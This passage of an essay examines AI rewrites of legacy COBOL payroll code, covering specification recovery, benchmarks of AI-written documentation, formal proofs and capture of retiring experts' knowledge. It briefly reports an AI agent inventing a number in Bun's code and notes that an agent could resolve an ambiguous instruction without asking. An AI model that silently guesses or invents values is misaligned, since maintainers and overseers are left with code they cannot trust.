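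People disagree about whether an AI can have a program's theory in Naur's sense. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that it cannot. In Dave's view, programmers build a theory by doing the work, whereas a language model only takes in the written results of other people's work, and its explanations merely look like the product of a theory. (Dave admits that this is partly an argument from authority.)

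This seems less convincing for agents than for chatbots. An agent that spends days translating a program, running it and finding its own mistakes does much of what Naur's programmers did. Naur also defined a theory by what it lets a person do, and if an AI can do all of that reliably, it is hard to say what it lacks. But part of a program's theory concerns the world outside the program, such as a court order that the code does not mention.

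Even if an AI had the whole theory, that would not give it to the payroll staff. Lin and colleagues stress that a person can read an explanation without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Staff who only read explanations may be unable to tell good ones from bad ones.

An explanation may also repeat the code's errors. Suppose the old program dropped fractions of a cent from the overtime rate, but an agent wrote the new one to round to the nearest cent. A clerk asks a second agent how the new program calculates overtime, and it reads the new code and accurately replies that the program rounds to the nearest cent. The clerk now knows what the program does but not that it is wrong. An agent with access to the old code could spot the difference, unless it misunderstands how COBOL handles money in the same way as the first agent.

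To see how much such shared beliefs matter, take a hypothetical agent that gets 20 of 1,000 rules wrong and a reviewing agent that misses one error in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, about two errors remain, and a second reviewer whose mistakes are also unrelated would probably find those. But suppose half of the 20 errors come from a misunderstanding that all the agents share. The reviewer misses all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 remain. Adding reviewers with the same misunderstanding cannot bring the number below ten.

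Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, because it would probably miss somewhat different errors. Using a different source of evidence may help more. The office could ask an agent to work out December pay from the labour agreement alone, without showing it either program, and compare the results. That check would be independent in the sense the argument requires, even though no human performed it.

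Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. But nobody has proved human review adequate either, and Anthropic's engineers missed bugs that its AI reviewer would have caught. A better reason to keep people involved is that some questions are not about code. Yao supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI carries out every task flawlessly once someone specifies the goal. Such an AI would pay group 7 exactly what the office asked it to. The employer, the union or a court would still have to decide what to ask for, and they could not do this sensibly without knowing something about the rule.

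### Nobody reads compiler output either

Programmers trust compilers without reading their output, and Chan and colleagues use programming languages as an example of how automation can help oversight. A developer who writes in a modern language can build far more complex software than one who writes assembly, and it still does roughly what the developer intended. AI could be the next step, with staff stating the pay rules in English and an agent writing the code. Reading the Java would then be as unusual as reading machine instructions is now, and Selsam's remark about barely looking at raw code would be a sign of progress.

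English, however, has no fixed definition like the one that determines whether a compiler's output is correct. Suppose the office asks for double time for group 7 "in the last pay period of December". That could mean the last period that ends in December or the last one with a payday in December, and these differ if employees are paid for late December on 3 January. A compiler would apply a fixed rule or reject the line. An agent might ask which period the office meant, or it might choose one without asking, as an agent did when it made up a number in Bun's code.

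An agent translating an old COBOL program works from code, which has a more exact meaning than English, and people can run both versions to see whether they agree. In this respect a rewrite is quite like compiling, though the comparison is weaker in others. Once the tests are good enough, it may be reasonable to stop reading the translation line by line.

| | Compiler | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
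| **What it works from** | Source code in a language with a fixed definition | Old code, instructions in English, and guesses where these leave gaps |
| **What makes the result correct** | The definition of the language | Matching the old program, except where the old program was wrong |
| **Result of running it twice** | Normally the same | Often different |
| **Who finds its mistakes** | Everyone who uses the compiler | Mostly the one organisation that uses the new program |
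| **What people maintain afterwards** | The source code they wrote | The code the AI wrote |

I think the most important difference between compiling a program and rewriting a system with AI is what people maintain afterwards. A programmer who compiles a program keeps working on the source code, so they don't need to understand the output. An organisation that rewrites a system usually retires the old source code and maintains the new code instead. If its staff do not read the new code, they may have nothing else to read.

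Chan and colleagues note that compilers have bugs too, and that these can cause subtle problems. But they are rare, partly because many people use the same compiler and report what goes wrong. The payroll office's new program lacks this protection because nobody else runs it.

The comparison would work much better if the office had a specification that people could read and approve, such as a table of overtime cases showing what each employee should get. Staff could then check the table instead of the Java, much as programmers read source code instead of machine instructions. Someone would still have to decide what goes in the row for group 7 in December, because the old program can supply only the amount it has always paid.

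## Can the missing rules be recovered from the code?

Specification recovery means using a system's code, data and running behaviour to work out what the system is supposed to do. In the payroll office, it should produce something like that table of overtime cases. A thorough recovery has seven steps. The overtime exception for group 7 is a hard test of them because it is rare, undocumented and possibly obsolete.

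### From a payment back to a rule

Engineers start by mapping which programs exist, which ones start which others, and which files and tables they share. Much of this work involves following COBOL's CALL statements, and GitHub suggests having its Copilot assistant draw them as a diagram. But programs can also affect each other without a call. For example, a personnel program might write everyone's group code to a file at night, and the payroll program might read that file in the morning. Anthropic argues that AI is particularly useful for finding such links. The map still leaves out anything people do by hand, such as the clerk's December corrections.

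The next step is program slicing. An engineer picks one value, such as an employee's overtime pay, and a tool finds the statements that can affect it, without running the program. Suppose the payroll program contains these lines:

```
1  MOVE 1.5 TO OT-FACTOR
2  IF GROUP-CODE = 7 AND PERIOD-NO = 25
3     MOVE 2 TO OT-FACTOR
4  END-IF
5  ADD OT-HOURS TO YEAR-HOURS
6  MULTIPLY HOURLY-RATE BY OT-FACTOR GIVING OT-RATE
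7  SUBTRACT LEAVE-TAKEN FROM LEAVE-BALANCE
8  MULTIPLY OT-RATE BY OT-HOURS GIVING OT-PAY
```

The tool works backwards from line 8, where OT-PAY depends on OT-RATE and OT-HOURS. Line 6 calculates OT-RATE from the hourly rate and OT-FACTOR. Lines 1 and 3 set OT-FACTOR, and line 2 determines whether line 3 runs. The tool leaves out lines 5 and 7 because they change other values. In a real system, it would continue into whichever programs supply the group code and the period number.

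Someone who had never heard of the exception would find it this way, however rarely it applies. That is a big advantage over replaying old transactions, which can easily miss a rare rule.

Traditional slicing tools build and follow a graph of all the dependencies and include anything that might matter, so a slice for net pay could contain most of the system. *SLICEMATE* (2025) adds that these tools are less practical for large systems written in several languages. Language models can handle incomplete or mixed code, but according to *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026), they often omit relevant statements, include irrelevant ones or invent code that the program does not contain. If a model left out line 2, the slice would not show the exception.

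*CoSTAR* describes a further difficulty with COBOL, which keeps variable definitions in a separate part of the program. The eight lines above therefore do not show how many decimal places OT-RATE can hold. Anyone who summarises them without looking up the definition will miss that the program cuts off fractions of a cent.

The third step is to state each rule in plain language, with a link to the lines of code it came from. In this example, the rule would be: "If the group code is 7 and the pay period is 25, pay overtime at double the hourly rate instead of one and a half times (lines 1 to 4)." A labour lawyer could understand it, and a programmer could check it in a minute.

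The link shows that a rule has some basis in the code, but the wording can still be wrong. If an AI wrote that group 7 gets double overtime "in December", the link would lead to the right lines, but the rule would be too broad, because period 26 also falls in December.

### What the running program adds

Engineers can also look for rules by watching the program run. In the fourth step, a tool records the program's values while it processes, say, a year of payslips, and lists the patterns that always held. It might report that net pay never exceeded gross pay and that the overtime factor was 1.5 except for group 7 in period 25. This can uncover a rule that is hard to find by reading the code because several programs implement it together.

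The patterns' accuracy depends on which runs the tool analyzes. From January to June the factor is always 1.5, so a tool given only runs from those months would wrongly report that it never changes. It would also report coincidences, such as nobody in group 7 earning less than $18 an hour.

Anthropic describes an agent that infers properties a program should have from its comments, function names and descriptions, then writes tests for them. The tests can expose a bug when the comments describe the intended behaviour correctly, but the agent would have little information to work from in a COBOL program with field names like WS-FIELD-01.

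Fifth, engineers write characterisation tests, which record what the program does now. If the old program pays $400 for ten hours of December overtime in group 7 at $20 an hour, they would save $400 as the expected answer, and a rewrite that paid $300 would fail. These tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so slicing should come first.

Sixth, the team runs the old and new programs side by side on live data. This can catch differences in behaviour even where nobody had listed a rule. Like a replay of old transactions, it misses any rule that the data does not trigger during the trial.

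Finally, a person has to judge each difference. *From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this at the IT services company Cognizant. Its agents collect rules from code, tests, tickets and documents. When they find a conflict they cannot resolve, they send a reviewer the evidence on both sides, a recommendation and a single question to answer. The system then permanently stores the decision and the reasons for it. If somebody had recorded the overtime exception this way when it was new, the payroll office would not have this problem.

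But some conflicts never reach a person. In Cognizant's system, a test normally overrides a document. If an old test requires double time but the labour agreement on file ended it in 1990, the agents might follow the test without asking anyone. The system also treats a behaviour as expected only if a rule, a step in a user's workflow and a test all support it. An exception that nobody tested or documented would fail that standard, though a reviewer might still see it in a list of gaps.

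### What only outside evidence can settle

By now the office would know when the exception applies, what it pays, where it is in the code and roughly how many people have received it, but not whether to keep it. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem: "Code does not determine a unique architecture, specification or intent".

The code can still help to narrow down the four possible reasons for the exception.

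| Possible reason | Clue in the code or data | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | A comment with a date or case number | The court's file |
| Labour agreement | The rule first appears in the year of a new agreement | That agreement and the ones that replaced it |
| Limitation in an old accounting system | The result goes into a file that no current system reads | The old system's manual, or someone who used it |
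| Fix for a bug | Another calculation in the slice underpays the same group | The repair ticket, or payslips from before the fix |

The bug is the only reason that engineers might work out almost entirely from the code, because they can see there that two errors cancel out. An AI agent could search old tickets and agreements for the other reasons much faster than a person could, provided somebody has kept and scanned those documents. A former programmer may remember the reasons that the search doesn't find.

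Sometimes common sense is enough to explain a rule. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, give the example of a telecoms program that blocked orders from suspended accounts, except orders to disconnect. The reason is easy to guess, since a customer who has stopped paying should still be able to leave. Ahmed and Galib also report seeing a translated program that compiled correctly but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts after fifteen years in use.

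Nobody could guess the reason for the group 7 exception that way. An AI could write a convincing paragraph for each of the four explanations, and whichever one ended up in the documentation would look like a fact. A recovered specification should therefore label every reason as a guess unless it links that reason to evidence from outside the code.

### How accurate are AI-written specifications?

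*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) checks AI-written documentation against the original program's behavior, without asking another AI to judge it. A model documents each of 200 publicly available COBOL programs, and software picks out claims that it can test, such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z". The software then runs the original program with suitable inputs to check whether each claim is true. This part is worth half of the total score, and documentation with no testable claims gets zero for it, so a model cannot do well by being vague.

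In January 2026 the five models scored 86% to 92% overall, and 89% to 91% of their behavioural claims were correct. Nikita and Thiyagarajan conclude that specialised COBOL tools significantly outperform general models, but their figures don't really support this. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, scored 90%, ahead of Amazon's specialised tool at 88%. Legacy Insights scored highest, but its lead over Claude came entirely from its marks for documentation quality.

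The benchmark has other weaknesses. It cannot run programs that need mainframe services, so it compares their documentation with fixed patterns instead. No human experts took the test, so it is unclear whether a score of 90% is good. The program counts in the paper differ from those on Nikita and Thiyagarajan's project page for three of the four difficulty levels.

It barely tests whether a model can explain why a rule exists. One component, worth 4% of the total score, compares the number of "why" words in the documentation with the number of "what" words. An invented reason would presumably score as well as a true one.

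These models are now several generations old, but later studies of other tools have also found gaps. Ahmed and Galib wrote eight small systems with 106 known rules and had an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, extract them. It found 92.3% of the rules on average. In one system it missed three of 13 rules, all thresholds inside nested conditions. In another it listed 25 rules where the expert had listed 12, and most of the extra ones were plausible rules that the expert had left out.

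A recovered rule could still be lost in the rewrite. When the same model wrote new code from these specifications, the code passed an average of 23% of the tests. However, some programs failed for technical reasons, and current models write far better code.

The largest of these studies, *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements* (Kalohia, 2026), covers 3.4 million lines of a financial company's code. A conventional parser analysed the code, and then an OpenAI model turned the results into rules and requirements. Experts agreed with 93% of the rules they checked in a sample of 158 programs. Kalohia mentions missed rules as a problem but does not say how many there were.

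The study is unusual in also counting errors in the manual analysis. Added up across the four types of code, its figures are:

| | Manual analysis | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,492 | 5,950 |
| Hours of work | 10,886 | 3,320 |

The tool led to about 8% more errors in less than a third of the time. That would be an excellent trade for many organisations, especially if they used some of the saved time for checking. But the study does not define an error, so a misspelt field name may count as much as a lost overtime rule. Kalohia also has an interest in good results, having promoted the software company EPAM's platform for this work (Kalohia and Liubushak (2025), in *Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code*).

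*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a score for predicting which AI-written code summaries people need to check. The score combines the model's confidence in its own wording with a second AI's estimate of how much of the code the summary covers. COBOL experts found 22 of 30 summaries acceptable, including 16 of the 17 with high scores.

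Colombo and colleagues suggest that organisations could use high-scoring summaries without review. That seems premature, because one bad summary out of 17 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 29%. The paper says in places that it tested 100 passages of code, but its results cover only 30. Colombo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than any Claude model in the January benchmark, so their lower success rate does not mean that AI has got worse at this task.

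| Study | What the AI described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikita and Thiyagarajan, January 2026 | 200 public COBOL programs | Overall scores of 86% to 92% |
| Ahmed and Galib, May 2026 | Eight invented systems of up to 310 lines | Found 92.3% of the known rules |
| Kalohia, July 2026 | A financial company's systems | Experts agreed with 93% of the sampled rules |
| Colombo and colleagues, November 2026 | 30 passages from a public demonstration system | Experts accepted 73% of the summaries |

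The chance of finding the group 7 exception is probably lower than the 90% these figures suggest, because an overtime rule for one group in one pay period is an unusual case. Colombo and colleagues found omissions in eight summaries. Three left out branches for unusual cases, three left out file-error handling, and two described data checks incompletely. Ahmed and Galib's tool also did worst on deeply nested conditions.

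Developers can also reduce omissions without switching to a better model. *CoSTAR* gave a small model the relevant variable definitions and trained it to include details that matter in a migration, such as rounding and overflow. On a company's own COBOL, the small model's summaries were about 8% more complete than those of the model the company was already using, which was nearly thirty times larger. A bank can run a model that small on its own computers, without sending its code to anyone.

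Sas and colleagues tested recovered documents by having an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries, sometimes from only a statement of the library's purpose and sometimes with recovered requirements and a description of the architecture as well. The extra documents made the new code's structure more like the original's but did not significantly change how many hidden tests it passed, which was about a third either way. This is only weak evidence against recovering rules from code, because the documents came mostly from a map of how the files depended on each other and could hardly have contained detailed rules. Such a map can help someone find a rule, but they still have to read the code to recover it.

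### Does AI remove the cost of understanding?

Anthropic claimed in its 23 February 2026 article on COBOL that AI had made old code so much cheaper to understand that teams could modernise a system in quarters instead of years. IBM replied the same day with *Lost in Translation*, in which Thomas (2026), the head of its software business, argues that translating code is not the same as modernising a platform.

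Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the tool its article recommends. IBM sells mainframes and its own AI assistant for mainframe code. Its shares fell nearly 13.2% that day, their worst fall since October 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*.

Thomas's main point is that a COBOL program on a mainframe depends on IBM's operating system, databases, security and transaction software, and translating the program moves none of these. A specification recovered only from the COBOL could also leave out protections that this software provides. For example, if the power fails halfway through a pay run, the transaction software may undo the unfinished updates so that nobody gets paid twice, even though the payroll program contains no code for this.

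But Anthropic and IBM disagree less than it seems from their headlines. Anthropic's main claim is about the cost of understanding code, and Thomas's own examples support it. One IBM client, a national social insurance organisation, used IBM's assistant to cut the time it took to find superfluous COBOL from about eight hours to about 30 minutes. Thomas also says roughly 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe, where the argument about IBM's platform mostly does not apply. Anthropic leaves the choice of a new architecture to the client's engineers.

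Kalohia's figures suggest that AI greatly reduces the work of understanding old code but does not eliminate it, since the work still took 3,320 hours, or nearly two years for one person. How much money this would save on a whole project is harder to estimate. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) mentions that Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million on a migration. Anthropic's claim is very important if most of that went on understanding old code, but IBM has the better argument if most of it went on the new platform. Neither Anthropic nor IBM gives this kind of breakdown.

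*CoSTAR*, which recommends understanding a system before migrating it, reports that DOGE's plan for Social Security's COBOL failed after nearly a year. The failure is weak evidence about the method because the agency was also losing many staff. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) concluded more cautiously, from its own research, that language models could speed up the work but still needed human oversight.

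Unlike Anthropic and IBM, Kalohia deals with rules whose reasons are missing from the code, and warns that recovered rules are "review candidates, not approved policies" because they may reflect outdated or unfair policies. The organisation's legal and policy staff still have to review them, and AI has reduced the work of reviewing rules far less than the work of recovering them.

### What a formal proof adds

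Even a very good set of tests checks only some of the cases a program could meet. A formal proof covers all of them, within stated limits. Engineers write down a property in mathematical language, and software called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the program has it. For the payroll rewrite, the property might be:

new(e, t) = old(e, t) for every employee e and pay period t

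Here, new and old are the amounts the two programs pay. A proof of this would cover group 7 in period 25 and every other rare case without anyone having to think of them.

Such proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone attempted them for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length, which is far more than a person could read but which a proof checker can process.

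EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specific ways of running code from these libraries, with inputs of less than 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OSS-Fuzz could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, so the proofs are a major advance.

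Proving that a payroll program does not crash falls far short of proving that it is correct. Not crashing means the same thing for every program, so engineers can prove it without first recovering a specification. But a payroll program that paid everyone nothing could meet that standard. To prove that the new program always pays the same amounts as the old one, engineers would also need an exact mathematical description of how the old COBOL behaves, including where it cuts off fractions of a cent.

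A proof also depends on everything the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The blogger found a memory bug in the runtime of Lean, the language and proof checker used for this version. The proof had not covered the runtime, which is the supporting software a program needs to run.

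Even a perfect proof leaves open whether the property was the right one. Suppose the payroll office considers two versions of the overtime rule:

- **Version A:** the overtime factor is 2 for group 7 in period 25, and 1.5 otherwise.
- **Version B:** the overtime factor is always 1.5.

An AI could write a program for each version of the rule and prove that the program follows it in every possible case. If the labour agreement ended double time in 1990, the first program would overpay group 7 every December even though its proof was correct. Proving that the new program matches the old one would guarantee the same overpayment. To choose between the two versions, the office needs the agreement, the court's file or somebody who remembers the rule.

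## Can experts' knowledge be recorded before they leave?

Somebody who remembers the overtime rule may still work at the payroll office but may leave soon. Knowledge capture means eliciting and recording what experts know before they leave. It takes many hours per person, so an organisation first has to decide whom to interview.

### Whose knowledge is at risk?

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large American public power company with three nuclear plants, describes a method it has used since 1999 in *Knowledge Retention*. TVA expected to lose 30% to 40% of its workforce within five years. It began by asking employees when they planned to retire. CNN Money (2006) reported that only about 40% answered the first survey, but the response rate rose to 80% and then to nearly 100% once TVA had convinced employees that their answers weren't binding.

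Managers then score each person from 1 to 5 on how soon they will leave and from 1 to 5 on how hard their knowledge would be to replace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), defines the scores as follows.

| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; a successor needs 3 to 5 years |
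| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but partly documented or shared; 2 to 4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared; 1 to 2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear, current procedures; under a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; new recruits need little training |

The manager multiplies the two scores. A total of 20 or more calls for immediate action, including a plan for retaining the person's knowledge.

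Suppose the payroll office's last COBOL programmer retires this year, so his departure date scores 5. A contractor knows part of the program, so the programmer's knowledge scores 4 and his total is 20 (5 × 4). The clerk who corrects group codes every December is the only person who remembers the union negotiations of the 1980s, so her knowledge scores 5. But she plans to leave in the fourth calendar year from now, so her departure date scores 3 and her total is only 15 (3 × 5).

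The programmer therefore gets immediate attention and the clerk does not, even though a successor might need five years to learn her job and she will leave before then. The IAEA partly corrects for this by separately recommending a plan for anyone whose knowledge scores 5.

A rewrite may also end an expert's job before she planned to retire, which would make her retirement date the wrong date to use. Canada cut its pay advisers' posts on the government's schedule, regardless of the advisers' plans. If the payroll office plans to cut the clerk's job when the new program starts next spring, her departure scores 5 and her total is 25.

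Managers can misjudge the knowledge score too. The IAEA warns that they tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable, and recommends that they review the scores together. At TVA, plant managers worried about losing an engineer called Ron, until they found that two or three others knew each of his systems nearly as well. In a payroll office, managers seem more likely to rate someone too low. A manager who has never heard of the December corrections might give the clerk a 2.

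The method is still in use, for example in the *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) of Eskom, South Africa's state power company. But there is little evidence of how much knowledge it saves. The IAEA suggests that a programme could count as successful if staff complete more than 80% of their retention plans. This measures whether staff carried out the plans, not whether anyone can now do the expert's job.

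### What should the interviewer ask?

TVA's interviewers start with general questions, such as "What knowledge will the TVA miss most when you leave?" They then ask about particular tasks, about facts such as contacts and manuals, and about what tends to go wrong. Managers decide afterward which items are worth saving.

The answers led to different remedies. A foreman called Byron could judge corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a certain wrench and listening, so TVA had him coach colleagues and filmed him at work. Donna, who prepared several reports once a year, already had detailed files and only needed to explain them to her successor. TVA also considers removing the need for the knowledge, for example by replacing an old machine that only one person can repair. A software rewrite can remove the need to know what cryptic COBOL field names mean, but not the need to know the reason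 behind an overtime rule.

General questions work only if people are aware of what they know. If asked about her job, the clerk might say only that she checks the codes in December. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide as they work, including things they wouldn't think to mention. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* dates one of these methods to 1988, when Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in a US Army project on how fire commanders make decisions.

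The interviewer takes the expert through one difficult event several times, in more detail each time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in *Critical Incident Technique*, describes a closely related method and advises choosing a rare or challenging incident and interviewing the person who made the main decisions. With the clerk, the interview might go like this:

| Stage | What the interviewer does | A question for the clerk |
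|---|---|---|
| Choose an incident | Looks for a case where her judgement mattered | When did a December pay run nearly go wrong? |
| Build a timeline | Hears the whole story, then puts the events and decisions in order | What had you seen before you held back the payment? |
| Go deeper | Returns to each decision and asks about clues, goals and alternatives | Why did you suspect the group code and not the hours? |
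| Ask "what if" | Changes the facts | What if he had transferred in October? |

She might explain that the list of transfers always arrives after the December run, and that somebody in labour relations used to phone her with the names. The interviewer would then know about a step that isn't in any manual and another person to interview.

A past incident helps because it gives the interviewer and the expert something specific to discuss. An expert makes most routine decisions without noticing, but an unusual case forces her to stop and think. The office can also check parts of her story against old payslips. Still, memories of old events can be wrong, and if nobody ever disputed the overtime exception, discussing past incidents won't reveal it. So the interviewer should also bring the list of rules that engineers have recovered from the code and ask about the strange ones.

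### How much do experts leave out?

The best measurements come from surgeons. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, all reputed to be outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy to trainees. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, the surgeons described the procedure again from memory. A researcher then reviewed the films with them in a cognitive task analysis and used the results to draw up a checklist of steps and decisions.

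While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but had explained how to do only 26% to 50% of them. They had described 25% to 43% of the decisions, such as how hard they could push without hurting the patient. Sullivan and colleagues explain that skills become automatic with practice, so experts lose conscious access to what they are doing.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of ten trauma surgeons, some of whom described a procedure without help.

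| Study | Experts | Decision steps left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues, 2008 | 3 colorectal surgeons | 57% to 75% |
| Clark and colleagues, 2012 | 10 trauma surgeons | Nearly 70% in the unaided group |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis*, 2014 | 3 experts teaching a cricothyrotomy | 73% on average |

The samples are tiny, and the 2014 checklist contained only five decisions. The researchers also built their checklists from the same kind of interview they were testing, so the lists would miss any decision that no surgeon could put into words, and surgeons may omit more than the percentages show. But surgery is more manual than payroll, and a clerk may find her work easier to describe. The percentages may not apply to other work, but it would be unwise to assume that an expert's own account is complete.

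In the 2014 study, experts described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% when an interviewer prompted them, which still left out about a third. If experts left out steps independently of each other, two of them would both miss about 12% of the steps and three would all miss about 4%. Experts probably overlook many of the same steps, but this is still a good reason to interview several. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that an analysis needs two to five experts, though the payroll office may have only one.

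They also cite an estimate that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours. Clark, who has written about and promoted the method for decades, reports in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* that healthcare teaching based on it increases learning by 45% on average compared with other ways of analysing a task. A gain that large would easily justify the analyst's time in surgery. An office could spare that much time to record the clerk's knowledge, but hardly everyone's.

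### Recording decisions when people make them

Writing down the reason for a decision at the time takes much less work than getting it from somebody thirty years later. Software developers do this with architecture decision records, short notes that each explain one important choice. The programmer Michael Nygard popularised the format in 2011. His records have a title, a status, the context, the decision and its consequences. Developers usually store the records beside the code and mark old ones as replaced instead of deleting them.

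The payroll office can still write one for the overtime exception during the rewrite, provided it is honest about what it doesn't know:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Title** | Keep double overtime for group 7 in pay period 25 |
| **Status** | Accepted by the head of payroll; review before next December |
| **Context** | The old program pays double instead of time and a half. The reason is unknown. A clerk recalls a union dispute in the 1980s, but nobody has found the agreement. Twelve people received the higher rate last year. |
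| **Decision** | The new program keeps the exception while a lawyer looks for a court order or agreement. |
| **Alternative rejected** | Dropping it now, because that might break a court order |
| **Consequences** | If the exception has lapsed, the office overpays by about $1,200 a year. |

An auditor could see from this record that the office had kept the exception on purpose, and the next programmer could see whom to ask before changing it. The record also separates what the clerk remembers from established fact.

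However, people write these records only when they realise they are making a decision. The agent that put a temporary 64 into Bun's code left a comment, but a tired programmer working around a fault may write nothing. Even a large collection of records would not amount to what Naur called a theory.

### Can AI do the interviewing?

In the 1980s, companies tried to put experts' knowledge into expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by applying if-then rules. Engineers first had to get the rules from the specialists, which was slow. If a clerk said she checked transfers that looked odd, for example, an engineer had to turn "odd" into conditions a machine could test. *Elenchus* (2026) credits the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with identifying this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in 1977.

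Language models make that translation less necessary. *BC Protocol* (2026), a paper on interviewing experts to produce training material for AI, points out that models need reasoning written in ordinary language, not formal rules. The clerk could explain "odd" with a few examples. But she would still have to think of the examples, and the surgeons left things out at that stage.

An AI interviewer can at least cover topics systematically. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes one that asks people what they need from new software. It first reads requirements documents from the same field and arranges their topics in a tree. After each answer, it asks about the most relevant topic that the conversation hasn't covered well, until it runs out of topics or reaches a limit. An interviewer like this would probably have asked Canada's pay advisers about retroactive pay. It would be less likely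 to ask about group 7, because no other employer's documents mention it.

AI could also help to find the right person. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that questions employees about a table of data, criticises its own notes and follows up when someone suggests a colleague. It obtained complete knowledge of the table in 94.9% of cases across 864 simulations, sometimes without reaching the only specialist. However, the employees were also language models, and they were given facts that were already in words, so the test contained hardly any tacit knowledge. It also didn't simulate employees' fear of losing their jobs.

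Another approach is to skip the interview and study what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child had made a maths mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The model wrote guidance on how experts respond. They compared this with a three-step framework that other researchers had developed through cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors. About 450 people who had never tutored maths then replied to similar mistakes, some with guidance and some without, and GPT-4o scored their replies out of 10 for usefulness and caring.

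| Guidance given to the novices | How far they scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| The framework from expert interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guidance, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guidance, based on the conversations | −0.09 (slightly above) |

The paper's title overstates this result. The advantage over the interviews came mainly from a more caring tone, and the replies were not significantly more useful. Still, the model turned encouragement into explicit steps, whereas the framework listed it among many options. The model may therefore have picked up a habit that the experts did not think to emphasise.

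The payroll office couldn't easily copy this. GPT-4o did about as well as the interviews even without the conversations, presumably because its training data included a lot about teaching, but no model has been trained on this office's overtime exception. The office also doesn't have 320 similar decisions by its clerk that show her reasoning. For her December corrections, though, a record of the codes she changed each year might be enough to reveal the pattern.

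Old emails, tickets and recorded calls might contain the missing reasons. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests how well AI agents find such hidden knowledge in the records of an artificial company. The best agent was correct in 18 of 24 runs, while four of the six models were correct in six or fewer. Every agent sometimes found a rule that a person had stated on a call. But on two questions where only dates and small marks in the data pointed to the right record, the agents succeeded once in 72 runs. AI searches therefore seem most useful for reasons that somebody once stated. If nobody ever mentioned why group 7 gets double time, searching the emails probably won't reveal it.

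### Why experts may not want to help

TVA's experts were retiring anyway, and the company wanted to train successors. But a clerk whose employer is replacing her system with AI may reasonably suspect that she will lose her job if she gives a good interview. The IAEA lists fear of losing status or work among the reasons people withhold what they know, and says some regard their knowledge as their own intellectual property. Others don't believe they know anything valuable.

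An organisation that wants honest answers should probably settle what will happen to people's jobs before interviewing them. It could guarantee the clerk's job until well after the switch, or agree to pay her as a consultant once she retires, which the IAEA also lists as a way to pass on knowledge. Neither promise would help much if managers had already broken a similar one to her colleagues.

Recording experts also raises privacy questions. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes turning interviews and think-aloud recordings from the energy industry into an AI agent that colleagues can question, and discusses the ethics of making a digital profile of how someone thinks. The clerk would at least know about such recordings. Searching years of email is more intrusive, because the people who wrote it never agreed to this use, and a payroll office's messages mention illnesses, debts and union disputes.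 Staff who know that an AI reads everything may also stop writing frank remarks such as "the program always gets this wrong, so I fix it by hand", which are the remarks the search is meant to find.

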